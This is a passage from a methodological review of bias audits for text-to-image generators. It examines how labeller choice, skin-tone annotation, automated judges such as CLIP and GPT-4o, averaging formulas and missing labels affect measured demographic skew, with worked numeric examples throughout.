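The choice of labeller matters more for some results than for others. The distance from the census is half the sum of the absolute differences between the measured and census shares, so relabelling 5 of every 100 images can change it by at most 0.05. The average distances for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast were 0.310 and 0.312, so a few different labels could reverse their order. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo averaged 0.452. Closing the gap between it and either of the others would take changes to at least 14 of every 100 labels, counting both generators together. The finding that Imagen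 4 Fast consistently overrepresented Hispanic people in prompts about places is less secure, because it relies on the least reliable category.

The census comparison has another problem that better labels can't solve. Census figures record how people describe themselves, while the image labels record how they look to others, and Hispanic people can have any appearance. Suppose 20% of a city's residents describe themselves as Hispanic, but viewers looking at photographs would recognise only 60% of them, take the rest for White, and never label anyone else Hispanic. A generator that reproduced the city's faces perfectly would then have a measured Hispanic share of 12%, and the audit would show a shortage of 8 percentage points. To avoid this, the auditor would need a target based on how viewers label photographs of the city's residents.

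### Skin tone, labellers and lighting

Annotators can disagree about skin tone, even though it is a physical property and may seem easier to label than race. The Monk Skin Tone scale divides it into ten steps. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol with instructions to ignore race and lighting. In a check on 1,000 people, they agreed exactly in 38.8% of cases and to within one step in 88%.

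A difference of one step can still matter. An audit might count steps 1 to 5 as light and 6 to 10 as dark. If one labeller puts 30 of 100 faces at step 5, another puts those same faces at step 6, and they agree on the rest, their shares of dark-skinned people differ by 30 percentage points.

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, first asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label skin tone in portraits. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose steps 3 to 5 and the American ones steps 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three images. The study covered 18 people in two lighting conditions, so one or two of those differences could be due to chance.

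The second experiment is stronger evidence. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled skin tone in 1,515 photographs of 19 people, with five annotators from each country per image. Labels differed significantly between countries, even though annotators within each country agreed closely, with reliability between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An auditor who recruits annotators from only one country could therefore get high agreement and miss that viewers elsewhere see the same faces as lighter or darker.

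Labels also depend on how labellers understand the task. In a pilot, dermatologists were more likely than photographers to try to judge the skin under a person's clothes. *Skin Deep* (2023) reports that the order in which annotators saw the skin tones affected how uncertain they said they were.

Lighting is a bigger problem for automated measurement than for trained people. Schumann and colleagues took the median of the labels from all five countries and compared it with labels by the scale's creator. The average difference was 0.78 steps in both good and poor light. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites experiments in which lighting, camera or background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step. Generators often add cinematic lighting and colour effects, so Balestri adjusted the colours of 3,200 images before measuring skin tone. Mucher and colleagues averaged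 the colour of the skin pixels and list lighting and shadows as sources of error. A skin tone measure that responds to lighting has poor discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach's term for how well a measure avoids capturing things it isn't meant to measure. Human labels are also imperfect, but they may be better than measuring the pixels directly.

### An audit without identity labels

Luccioni and colleagues avoided assigning a gender or ethnicity to individual images. They compared images of workers with images from prompts that named an identity:

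1. They combined 17 ethnicity phrases with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" to make 68 prompts, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 together produced 2,040 images from these prompts.
2. A vision-language model turned each image into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 groups of similar images.
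3. The generators then drew people in 146 professions, and the researchers assigned each of these images to one of the 24 clusters.
4. They described each cluster by the identity phrases that appeared most often in its prompts.

The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the profession images. Its identity images came mostly from prompts that named a man or did not specify a gender, and its most common ethnicity phrases were "Caucasian" and "White".

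To compare the generators with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues added up the clusters in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases. They also sorted the professions into five groups by the share of women in the workforce. The table shows three of these groups.

| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
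| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle group | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The method works well for comparing generators. DALL-E 2 scores far below the other two in every row, and a separate analysis of automatic captions ranked all three in the same order. Clusters can also capture combinations of gender and ethnicity that separate scores for each would miss.

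The comparison with the workforce is harder to interpret, because the percentages for the generators are shares of images in certain clusters, not shares of women. The second-largest cluster, for instance, mixes images from prompts for women and for non-binary people. If these clusters contained 90% of the images that viewers see as women and 5% of the others, a generator with exactly 47.1% women would score 45.0%. Someone would have to label images to find the actual rates.

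The method also relies on the words in the prompts to give the clusters their meaning, but generators don't always draw what the prompt requests. And the embeddings come from a model that may have its own biases. Luccioni and colleagues avoid labelling individual images, but a claim that women are underrepresented still depends on which images viewers would see as showing women.

### Stereotype ratings in IMPLICIT-Bench

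Human judgement is even harder to avoid when the score measures how strongly an image depicts a stereotype. Dai and colleagues checked the two model judges used to build IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, against twelve student volunteers from their own research group. The check used 100 of the benchmark's 1,831 units, chosen at random. Each unit pairs a subject with a stereotypical attribute and its opposite, such as a mover who is a man or a woman.

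For each unit, the raters first said whether the association was a real stereotype. They answered "yes" in 75.9% of cases, "unsure" in 16.8% and "no" in 7.3%. They then rated three images from 0 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced which image. Images averaged 3.78 when the prompt named the stereotypical attribute, 3.17 when it was neutral and 1.60 when it named the opposite attribute.

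The average correlation between two raters was 0.65. Qwen3-VL's correlation with people was 0.76 and Gemma-4's was 0.78. The models may seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another, but the comparison is uneven. The model figures use the average of all twelve raters, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. For k comparable raters whose correlation in pairs is r, the expected correlation between one more person and the group's average is

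r / √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

With r = 0.65 and k = 12, this gives 0.79, so both models did about as well as another rater would. The table shows a large difference between types of stereotype that is not visible in the overall figures.

| Stereotypes | Images | Between two raters | One more rater and the average (calculated) | Qwen3-VL and the average | Gemma-4 and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
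| Race, gender, profession, age | 228 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All others | 72 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The second row includes religion, nationality, disability, socioeconomic status and a second set of race stereotypes. Dai and colleagues kept that set out of the visible group because its results changed with another judge. The row covers only 24 units, so its figures are rough, but the difference between the two rows is statistically significant for both models.

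Agreement between people falls only slightly in the second row, while agreement between models and people falls much further. Human disagreement therefore can't explain most of the models' poor results. On religion, for example, the correlation between two raters was 0.71, but each model's correlation with the raters' average was only 0.57.

Agreement might be lower among the wider public, since all the raters belonged to one research group. Dai and colleagues also removed a thirteenth rater because that rater's correlation with the others was about 0.3, below the minimum of 0.4 set in advance. Such a rule removes careless raters, but it can also remove someone who sincerely sees the images differently.

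Dai and colleagues show two images on which people and models disagreed sharply. The prompt for the first was "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path." People gave the image an average racial stereotype score of 4.25, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. The researchers think the raters reacted to the combination of a resort and a member of its service staff, which the model missed.

The second image came from the prompt "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall", which was meant to counter a gender stereotype. People rated the image 0.42 and both models rated it 4. The models apparently treated the trophies as a masculine cue, even though the picture showed a woman. A correct gender label wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about whether a masculine object still counts as a stereotype when it belongs to a woman.

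Dai and colleagues also used two tests to check whether an image can show each type of attribute at all, this time with Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 as judges. If a generator can draw an attribute and a judge can recognise it, the prompts for the stereotype and for its opposite should both succeed, and the judge should rarely answer "neither" when asked which attribute a neutral image shows.

Socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality failed both tests. Both prompts succeeded in at most 12% of cases, compared with 53% for gender according to Qwen3-VL. The judges also answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral images. For these attributes, a low stereotype rate doesn't show that the generator avoids the stereotype. The tests can't distinguish a generator that fails to draw an attribute from a judge that fails to recognise it, but either failure makes the score uninformative.

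Even across the whole benchmark, the judges differed in how often they answered "neither". Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of neutral images and GPT-5.4 in 37.0%. The direction of the bias is still much more certain than its size, because the judges chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images and both found the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite.

### When perceived labels are the right reference

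The best reply to the critics is that many audits make claims about appearance, not identity. Mucher and colleagues describe a child who asks for pictures of a lawyer and keeps getting White men. The possible harm comes from what the child sees, even though the generated lawyers have no ancestry. For a claim like this, labels of perceived attributes are the right reference. Schumann and colleagues similarly recommend self-reports for studying how a model treats its users' identities, and labels from other people for studying perceived attributes, including those in generated images.

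This reply requires labellers who resemble the audience. Schumann and colleagues suggest recruiting them from the region where people will use the system, if the auditor knows which region that is. For difficult images, they advise at least ten ratings instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions. The reply also requires auditors to report disagreement among labellers, because a majority vote can hide it.

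Suppose everyone sees 20 of 100 faces as Hispanic and 40 as White. The other 40 are ambiguous, and for each of them 40% of viewers would say "Hispanic" and 60% "White". The average viewer labels 20 + 0.40 × 40 = 36 faces as Hispanic. The next table shows the expected share when a majority of randomly chosen labellers decides each label.

| Labellers per image | Hispanic share by majority vote |
|---|---|
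| 1 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 34.1% |
| 5 | 32.7% |
| 25 | 26.2% |
| Very many | 20.0% |

Adding labellers moves the result further from what the average viewer sees, because a larger panel more reliably gives every ambiguous face the label that most viewers would choose. Leaving out the ambiguous faces produces a third figure, 20 of 60, or 33%. An auditor could instead report that 20% of the faces look Hispanic to everyone, that viewers disagree about another 40%, and that the average viewer sees 36% as Hispanic.

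Majority voting is useful when disagreement comes from carelessness. If everyone sees a face as White but each labeller clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, a vote among three reduces the error rate to 0.7%. To tell careless mistakes from real differences in perception, an auditor can show some images to the same people again later. They are unlikely to repeat a careless mistake but should repeat a settled opinion. Letting people choose more than one answer helps identify those who find two labels equally reasonable.

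The correction methods differ in how well they handle ambiguous images. Guerdan and colleagues warn that prediction-powered inference can mislead if it relies on a single supposedly correct label for each item. The method works with averages, though, so an auditor can enter 0.4 for a face that 40% of labellers see as Hispanic. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, however, needs every reference image to belong to one group before it can calculate class accuracy.

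Balanced reference sets have a similar problem. The procedure described earlier replaces every image on which labellers disagree, which gives a clean test of the metric on clear cases but doesn't show how the metric handles ambiguous ones. Ambiguous images may be common for race, where even the two *EquiSteer* annotators agreed much less than on gender. An auditor can keep the rejected images as a second reference set and compare the share of people who choose each label with the share the model assigns.

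## What it means when the metric and the reference images disagree

Even after an auditor has decided whose labels to use, the automated score may differ from the score those labels give. The metric may be wrong, the reference images may be unsuitable, or the two scores may measure different things. Three recent papers contain such disagreements, and in several of them a bad metric is at most part of the explanation.

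### A racial skew that CLIP understated

Gaintseva and colleagues relied mainly on CLIP to measure how far their debiasing method moved the generators SDXL and SANA towards equal shares. To check CLIP, they had two annotators label 600 images, 200 each for gender, race and eyeglasses. The annotators did not know which images came from a debiased generator or how CLIP had labelled them.

For race, the annotators chose the same label out of five for about 79% of the SDXL images and 80% of the SANA images, but CLIP's label matched each annotator's for only 48% to 55%. Most of this mismatch comes from CLIP's errors. If the difficulty of the task explained it, CLIP's labels would match each annotator's about as often as the annotators' labels match each other.

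The sample was too small to measure a parity gap in each of eight professions, so the researchers had GPT-4o label about 1,600 images for each generator and attribute. On the race images in the human check, GPT-4o agreed with one annotator 95% of the time and with the other 83% to 86%, which makes it a reasonable substitute for detecting errors as large as CLIP's. However, these figures exclude about a fifth of the race images, which GPT-4o labelled "uncertain".

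CLIP's label matched GPT-4o's for 26% of the people GPT-4o labelled White in SDXL images and 5% of those in SANA images. CLIP often labelled the others Latino or Asian. The table shows the average parity gap before and after debiasing.

| Attribute | Generator | Labels on which CLIP and GPT-4o agree | Gap from CLIP labels | Gap from GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | SDXL | 59.5% | 0.145 → 0.095 | 0.243 → 0.085 |
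| Race | SANA | 45.7% | 0.216 → 0.127 | 0.286 → 0.117 |
| Eyeglasses | SDXL | 67.8% | 0.282 → 0.172 | 0.289 → 0.088 |
| Eyeglasses | SANA | 87.1% | 0.309 → 0.221 | 0.269 → 0.165 |
| Age | SDXL | 71.7% | 0.274 → 0.160 | 0.263 → 0.074 |
| Age | SANA | 73.1% | 0.382 → 0.093 | 0.394 → 0.103 |
| Body type | SDXL | 54.1% | 0.327 → 0.199 | 0.257 → 0.098 |
| Body type | SANA | 56.0% | 0.392 → 0.287 | 0.365 → 0.210 |

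For race, the gaps CLIP measures are too small before debiasing and slightly too large afterwards. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 80% of the people in a set look White and 5% belong to each of the other four groups, which gives a gap of 0.24. If CLIP labels 26% of the White people correctly, splits the rest evenly between Latino and Asian, and labels everyone else correctly, it counts 21% White, 35% Latino and 35% Asian, and the measured gap is 0.12. On a set with 20% from each group, the same error rates give a measured gap of 0.06 when the true gap is 0. A method that removed the skew completely would therefore appear to reduce the gap from 0.12 to 0.06, when it actually reduced it from 0.24 to 0.

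CLIP therefore failed to measure how strong the racial skew was, but the finding that debiasing reduced it stands. Gaintseva and colleagues call the CLIP results conservative for every attribute, but their figures don't quite support that. On SANA, the reduction for age is 76% with CLIP and 74% with GPT-4o, and CLIP overstated the original body-type gap on both generators.

Eyeglasses also show how the choice of labelling model can change a ranking. SANA starts with a larger gap than SDXL under CLIP labels but a smaller one under GPT-4o labels. CLIP chose between the captions "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a person wearing eyeglasses", and the first also fits people with glasses. It detected glasses on only 48% of the people wearing them in SDXL's images, while BLIP, which was given a direct question about glasses, detected them on 97%.

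The results on SANA can't show whether debiasing helped until someone explains why they conflict. In a test with 1,000 images per profession, the average eyeglasses gap fell by 0.068 with CLIP labels but rose by 0.086 with BLIP labels. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, the BLIP gap fell from 0.234 to 0.175.

### Balanced overall but skewed within professions

For gender, the human labels seem to contradict the paper's main result. Annotators labelled 42% of 50 ordinary SDXL images as women, a gap of 0.080. The gap was about five times as large with CLIP labels (0.399) and GPT-4o labels (0.415). Debiasing also seems to widen the gap when it is measured with human labels. On SDXL, the gap rises from 0.080 to 0.110 with human labels but falls from 0.415 to 0.243 with GPT-4o labels. On SANA, it rises from 0.140 to 0.260 with human labels but falls from 0.480 to 0.146 with GPT-4o labels.

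Bad labels can't be the reason, because CLIP agreed with each annotator on at least 97% of the gender images. The human and automated gaps are different kinds of average:

pooled gap = |share of women in all images − 0.5|

within-profession gap = (1/k) × Σ |share of women in one profession − 0.5|, summed over k professions

The human figures are pooled gaps and the automated ones are within-profession gaps, and the two can differ widely. In the paper's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP labelled 7 of 1,000 nurses as men and 7 of 1,000 technicians as women. The two professions together have 1,000 men and 1,000 women, so the pooled gap is 0, but the within-profession gap is 0.493, close to the maximum of 0.5.

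The within-profession gap is the right one for most audits of occupational stereotypes, because a person who asks for a picture of a nurse sees only the skew for nurses. The pooled gap is better for other questions, such as whether men and women appear equally often in a whole image library.

The choice of average also affects comparisons between methods. In a separate test on SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues report both averages for their own method and for a rival, FairImagen. The pooled gap is 0.003 for their method and 0.105 for FairImagen, which makes their method look 35 times closer to parity. The within-profession gaps are 0.180 and 0.382, so by that measure their method is about twice as close, and the average profession still has a split of 68 to 32 under it.

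Averaging across professions explains most, but not all, of the apparent contradiction. When every profession contributes the same number of images, the pooled gap can't be larger than the within-profession gap, because skews in opposite directions can only reduce the pooled gap. Yet on SANA after debiasing, the pooled gap from human labels is 0.260, larger than the automated within-profession gap of 0.146.

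The metric and the reference images may disagree because the human sample is small. Women appear in 24% of the 50 images, so the 95% interval for their share runs from about 14% to 37%, which gives a pooled gap between 0.13 and 0.36. A gap of 0.146 is just inside that range, but the pooled gap could be that large only if nearly every profession leaned towards men. Otherwise, the 50 images must differ in some way from those GPT-4o labelled.

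The apparent harm from debiasing could also be sampling variation. The fall from 42% to 39% women on SDXL is one or two images. On SANA the fall is six images, and about one time in five, two samples of 50 from the same generator would differ by at least that much.

Calculating a within-profession gap from these human labels wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. Fifty images across eight professions is about six per profession, and with so few, even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average gap of about 0.16 by chance.

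### Surgeons in masks

The metric and the reference images can also disagree because many images have no label. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) gave several generators the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital." ChatGPT-5 described each image, and a program searched the descriptions for words that indicate a man or a woman. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 24% of the descriptions indicated a man and 42% indicated no gender, which leaves 34% for women. The generator's bias score for this prompt was 0.06, the lowest in the study.

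That score is a composite of three parts:

composite score = (parity difference + (1 − entropy) + stereotype share) / 3

The parity difference is the absolute difference between the shares of men and women, here |0.24 − 0.34| = 0.10. Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the categories, and a perfectly even spread scores 1. Other values in the paper fit only if "unknown" counts as a third gender. With three categories, shares of 24%, 34% and 42% look nearly even, with an entropy of 0.98. The stereotype share compares counts of stereotypical words and words that suggest diversity in the descriptions.

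Hiding faces lowers the parity difference even when the balance between men and women stays the same. If a generator draws 80 men and 20 women, the difference is 0.60. If surgical masks then hide the gender of half of each group, only 40 men and 10 women can be identified, and the difference falls to 0.30 even though 80% of the identifiable people are still men.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the visible surgeons lean slightly towards women, with a signed score of −0.17. The 42 unclear images leave a wide range of possible results for an audit of which gender the generator associates with surgery. If unmasked versions of all 42 had looked like men, the score would have been 0.32, and if they had all looked like women, −0.52. The low composite score therefore does not show that the generator draws equal numbers of men and women as surgeons.

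Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that masks hide a skew without correcting it, but still recommend prompts involving protective clothing as an immediate way to reduce bias. Their results give little support for this recommendation. Given the same prompt, Koala Lightning, a smaller generator, drew men in 91% of images and had a composite score of 0.76. The researchers leave a controlled comparison of prompts with and without protective clothing to future work.

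Some of the missing labels may also have causes other than masks. A description such as "a surgeon operating on a patient" has no gender word even if the surgeon's face is visible. The paper reports no human labels that could separate such cases from those caused by masks.

### A score with the wrong name

The same paper contains a problem that better labels could not fix. It calculates "bias amplification" as

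Σ |share of group − 1/k|, summed over k groups

and reads any value above 1 as evidence that the generator amplifies bias beyond its training data. But the formula contains no information about the training data. It measures how far the output is from equal shares. Koala Lightning's surgeons, with 91% men, 6% women and 3% unknown, score 0.58 + 0.27 + 0.30 = 1.15. If 80% of the surgeons in the training images were men, the generator amplified that skew. If 95% were men, it reduced it. The score is 1.15 in both cases.

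The threshold of 1 has no special meaning either. The highest possible value for k groups is 2 × (1 − 1/k), which is 1.00 for two groups and 1.33 for three. With only men and women as categories, a generator that drew nothing but men would not exceed the threshold. Koala Lightning exceeds it because "unknown" is a third category.

Gemini 2.5 Flash drew women in all 15 of its surgery images and received an amplification score of 0.00, which Jaiswal and colleagues take as confirmation that the model does not reinforce a stereotype. With three categories, the formula would give 1.33, the maximum. The reported score would fit a calculation that counts only the categories present in the output, because with one category the observed share and the target share are both 1.

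The same explanation fits another odd result. For a prompt about the most beautiful person in the world, 74% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated were White, and the model scored 1.08. For BK-SDM, a compressed model, the figures were 77.8% and 1.06. The formula gives exactly these scores if five ethnic categories appeared in one set of images and four in the other.

If the scores were computed that way, the metric would pass a balanced test, because equal numbers of men and women would score 0. A set containing only women would reveal the fault, because it would also score 0. Someone has to compare the formula with the claim to find that the name is wrong, because no set of output images could show this.

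### Two questions about the same concept

Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, describe a tool that helps people search for unexpected biases. For gender, it starts from 50 images of women and 50 of men, all drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). A user can then investigate a concept in two ways:

- In a forward query, CLIP measures whether the concept, such as "naked shoulders", fits the images of women better than those of men.
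- In an inverse query, SD3 draws five new images of the concept, such as a happy person, and CLIP measures whether they are closer to "man" or "woman".

Experts in AI and ethics used the tool to list possible biases. The researchers then had SD3 generate 50 new images for each concept and used FairFace to count the men and women in them. FairFace could label only images with a visible face.

The new images confirmed all four inverse queries, even with samples of only five. Images for "person" and "happy" leaned towards men, and those for "beautiful" and "dark skin" towards women. A sample of five often gives the right direction when the skew is strong. If a generator draws men 90% of the time, at least three of five images will show men in 99% of samples. At 60% men, that falls to 68%. But five images are too few to estimate the size of a bias well.

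The failures were mostly among the forward queries that had pointed towards women. For many of these concepts, the new images showed mostly men. Eschner and colleagues think the likely cause is that SD3 tends to draw men in general.

That explanation allows both results to be true. Suppose 30% of the women SD3 draws have bare shoulders, compared with 10% of the men. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, 75% of the people with bare shoulders are women, so the forward query points towards women. But if SD3 draws men 80% of the time when the prompt names no gender, the share of women among people with bare shoulders is

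(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.43

Most of the people in the new images, which SD3 generated from a prompt for bare shoulders, are men. This refutes the claim that such a prompt mostly produces women, but not the claim that SD3 draws women with bare shoulders more often than men. The forward query tests the second claim by comparing how SD3 draws women and men, while the validation tests the first by checking whom SD3 draws when the prompt names the concept.

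Some mismatches came from wording, so the score measured something other than the concept the user had in mind. The experts used "young" to mean young adults, but SD3 drew children. In another query, CLIP rated a dark silhouette as the best match for "black person" in a set that contained no Black people.

Eschner and colleagues also found a false alarm. In photographs of people labelled Latino and White, with equal numbers of men and women in each group, CLIP still associated "male" slightly more with the White group. They suggest that CLIP may treat White people as "more male". The photographs could also explain the difference, since they were balanced for gender and age but not, for instance, for beards or clothing. The association was much stronger in SD3's own images, so CLIP's error may explain only part of the bias measured there.

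With the concept "person", the same kind of test showed no significant difference between the two groups. It compared the distributions of similarity scores for 50 photographs per group. At that sample size, a significant result requires the distributions to differ by about 27 percentage points somewhere on the scale, and the measured difference was 16. This is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is neutral about "person", and it doesn't show that CLIP is neutral about "male".

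### What a false alarm refutes

A false alarm shows that a score of zero does not mean zero bias, but the metric can still rank generators correctly. Signed scores keep their order as long as the labelling accuracy for each class is the same across generators and the labels are better than chance.

Absolute scores are less robust. With MiVOLO's class accuracies of 99% for men and 81% for women,

measured signed score = 0.18 + 0.80 × correct signed score

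The table applies this to three invented generators.

| Generator | Correct signed score | Measured signed score | Correct rank by absolute score | Measured rank by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 (most biased) | 1 (most biased) |
| B | −0.20 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.22 | 3 | 2 |

Generator B's lean towards women nearly cancels the metric's lean towards men, so B looks almost unbiased. If all three generators had leaned towards men, the absolute scores would have ranked them correctly.

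The same shift can mislead the developer of a debiasing method. If the developer adjusts the method until the measured score is 0, the correct score is −0.18 / 0.80 = −0.225, and about 61% of the people in the images are women. The metric would indicate complete success, but human labellers would find a new skew towards women. A change from 80% to 70% men would still appear as an improvement, but smaller than it really was.

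Even signed scores can rank generators in the wrong order if the error differs between them. Filtering can also cause such differences, as it did when CLIP-Prob ranked Dreamlike as more biased than SD3.

### What a pass leaves open

A metric that passes a balanced test may still not rank skewed sets sensibly. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) studies formulas that combine results for several social groups into one fairness score. Its examples concern classifiers, but image audits with more than two groups also have to choose such a formula.

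The first comparison used five invented patterns of results for four groups. All the formulas gave their best score to the pattern in which the groups had equal results. In the other four patterns, the lowest result was 0.1 and the highest was 0.9, so a formula that used only the largest gap gave all four the same score. Four other formulas each ranked the patterns in a different order.

The researchers then trained seven models on census data about income and compared them across ten groups defined by sex and race. Every model ranked as the fairest under at least one formula. One model was the fairest under two formulas and the most biased under every formula that counted the gaps above a threshold.

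Two invented generators show the same effect for images. The target is 25% for each of four groups. The first generator produces them in shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the second in shares of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%. The second looks worse by parity gap (0.100 against 0.075), but the first looks worse by largest distance from the target (0.15 against 0.10). Both formulas give 0 for a balanced set, so a balanced set can't show which is more suitable. The auditor has to decide whether one dominant group is a more serious problem than a broader imbalance.

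### Finding the cause

It makes sense to check sampling variation first, because a difference that chance can explain needs no other cause. The auditor should check the concept last, since it is hard to judge while the labels or the comparison may still be wrong. After each check, the auditor should correct any errors and compare the scores again, because one mismatch can have several causes.

1. **Chance level.** Calculate what a balanced generator would score with the same number of images, and put an interval around both scores.
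2. **Class accuracy.** Compare the automated and human labels image by image, separately for each group. High agreement here, as with gender in the 600-image check, points to a later step.
3. **Missing labels.** Count the unclear and discarded images on both sides, and check whether one group loses more images than another.
4. **Averaging.** Recalculate both scores with the same formula, the same prompts and the same weight for each prompt.
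5. **Target distribution.** Check that both scores use the same target.
6. **Confounded reference set.** Repeat the test on images with more closely matched clothing, settings and poses. A mismatch that disappears came at least partly from the original images.
7. **Wrong concept.** Write down the claim that the score is supposed to support, and check whether the formula and the labels contain everything the claim mentions.

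The table shows which uses of the original score each cause affects.

| Cause | Zero point | Rankings | Before-and-after comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Too high for absolute scores and parity gaps, but right on average for signed scores | Unreliable for close scores, or when generators have different numbers of images | Small changes may be noise |
| Class accuracy | Shifted if the errors favour some groups | Signed scores keep their order if the accuracies are the same for every generator, but absolute scores may not | Real changes usually look too small, and a method that overshoots may look perfect |
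| Missing labels | Shifted if one group loses more labels, or if "unknown" counts as a group | Can change if generators differ in how many images are unclear | Hiding more faces can look like an improvement |
| Averaging | A pooled score of zero can hide opposite skews | Can reverse | Pooled and within-prompt scores can move in opposite directions |
| Target distribution | Marks a different set of proportions from the intended one | Can reverse | A step towards one target can be a step away from another |
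| Confounded reference set | Unknown until the auditor tests better-matched images | May still be right, because the fault is in the test | May still be right for the same reason |
| Wrong concept | Correct only for what the formula measures | Valid only for what the formula measures | Show a change in what the formula measures, which may not be the bias in question |

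## Whether a validation holds for new generators, prompts and judges

Auditors often measure a labelling model's accuracy on one set of images and then use the model on others. The views described earlier differ on whether this is safe. Auditors who rely on per-image agreement, or on the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can treat class accuracy as a fixed property of the model, while those who insist on a balanced test with matched clothing and settings expect it to change with the images.

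Reusing a validation requires assuming that the model labels the same share of women correctly in the new images as in the reference images, and likewise for men. Under this constant-error assumption, the proportions of women and men may change, but the assumption fails if the women look different, for example because more of them wear helmets. Teo and colleagues relied on it when they took CLEAM's class accuracies from photographs and applied them to generated faces.

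### A false gap between nurses and pilots

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women both as nurses and as pilots. The labelling model recognises 97% of the men in both occupations. It recognises 95% of the women among the nurses but only 80% among the pilots. The measured shares of women are

nurses: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 49.0%

pilots: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 41.5%

The audit would find a gap of 7.5 percentage points between the occupations where people would see none.

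The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't remove this gap if the auditor pools the reference images across occupations. With equal numbers from each, the pooled class accuracy for women is 87.5%, so the correction subtracts 0.03 from each measured share and divides the result by 0.875 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.845.

| Occupation | Correct share of women | Measured share | After one pooled correction | After separate corrections |
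|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 50% | 49.0% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Pilots | 50% | 41.5% | 45.6% | 50% |
| Gap | 0 points | 7.5 points | 8.9 points | 0 points |

The pooled correction gives exactly the right average but widens the false gap. Prediction-powered inference with one pooled sample would add 4.75 points to each share and leave the gap at 7.5 points. Either method needs human labels from each occupation the audit compares. About 75 women per occupation would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 95% and 80%.

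### Which errors stay constant

Gender labels on clear, front-facing portraits seem to transfer well. FairFace labelled gender correctly in 97% of the studio photographs that Wei and colleagues used as a first check, and it did about as well on faces from all eight of their generators and across all six emotions. Age labels are less stable. FairFace put 86% of people in the right age group in a photograph collection without children, but averaged 73% over three collections, two of which include children and adolescents.

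The constant-error assumption is weakest for images that don't clearly show the attribute. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, usually 60 per occupation. A human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then required four vision-language models to classify each remaining figure as male or female.

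| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Images labelled male, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The models are accurate when gender is visible, so an accuracy check on clear images would miss this problem. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, but gender is unclear in 30% of its images. A model that labels every clear image correctly and guesses the rest as Qwen2-VL did would count 61% women among makeup artists and 35% among firefighters, a 26-point difference that comes entirely from the guesses.

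When the researchers asked for a description instead of a forced choice, three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender, but the fourth, LLaVA, still described 80% of the delivery drivers as male. Allowing "unclear" as an answer should therefore help with most models, but an auditor has to check that the model uses it.

How much these guesses matter depends on the prompt and the generator. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) planned to use 200 images of astronauts but could label only 93, because most of the figures had helmets and no visible face. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found gender obvious in the vast majority of about 15,000 images of people in hospital professions, made by six generators, even though some figures wore surgical masks. It replaced only 68 images, mainly because they showed two people or none.

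Cropping the picture to each person reduces the influence of the scene, but the clothes remain visible. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink, the female association inside Qwen2-VL more than doubled. The test measured the model's internal activations, so it doesn't show how many labels would change.

Differences between generators are harder to judge, because many validations have too few images from each. MiVOLO's average error on single prompts, for example, was almost three times as large for Dreamlike as for Stable Diffusion 3. In one of the broadest checks, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of 614 photographs and 760 faces from 25 generators, with about 20 ratings per image. The researchers had decided in advance to require a correlation of at least 0.50 between their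 main automated scale and the human ratings. The correlation was 0.481, so they based their claims about human perception on the human ratings alone.

This is a good example of a rule that a metric can fail, but there are only about 30 generated faces per generator. With 30 images, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73, which is too wide to show whether the scale works equally well on each generator.

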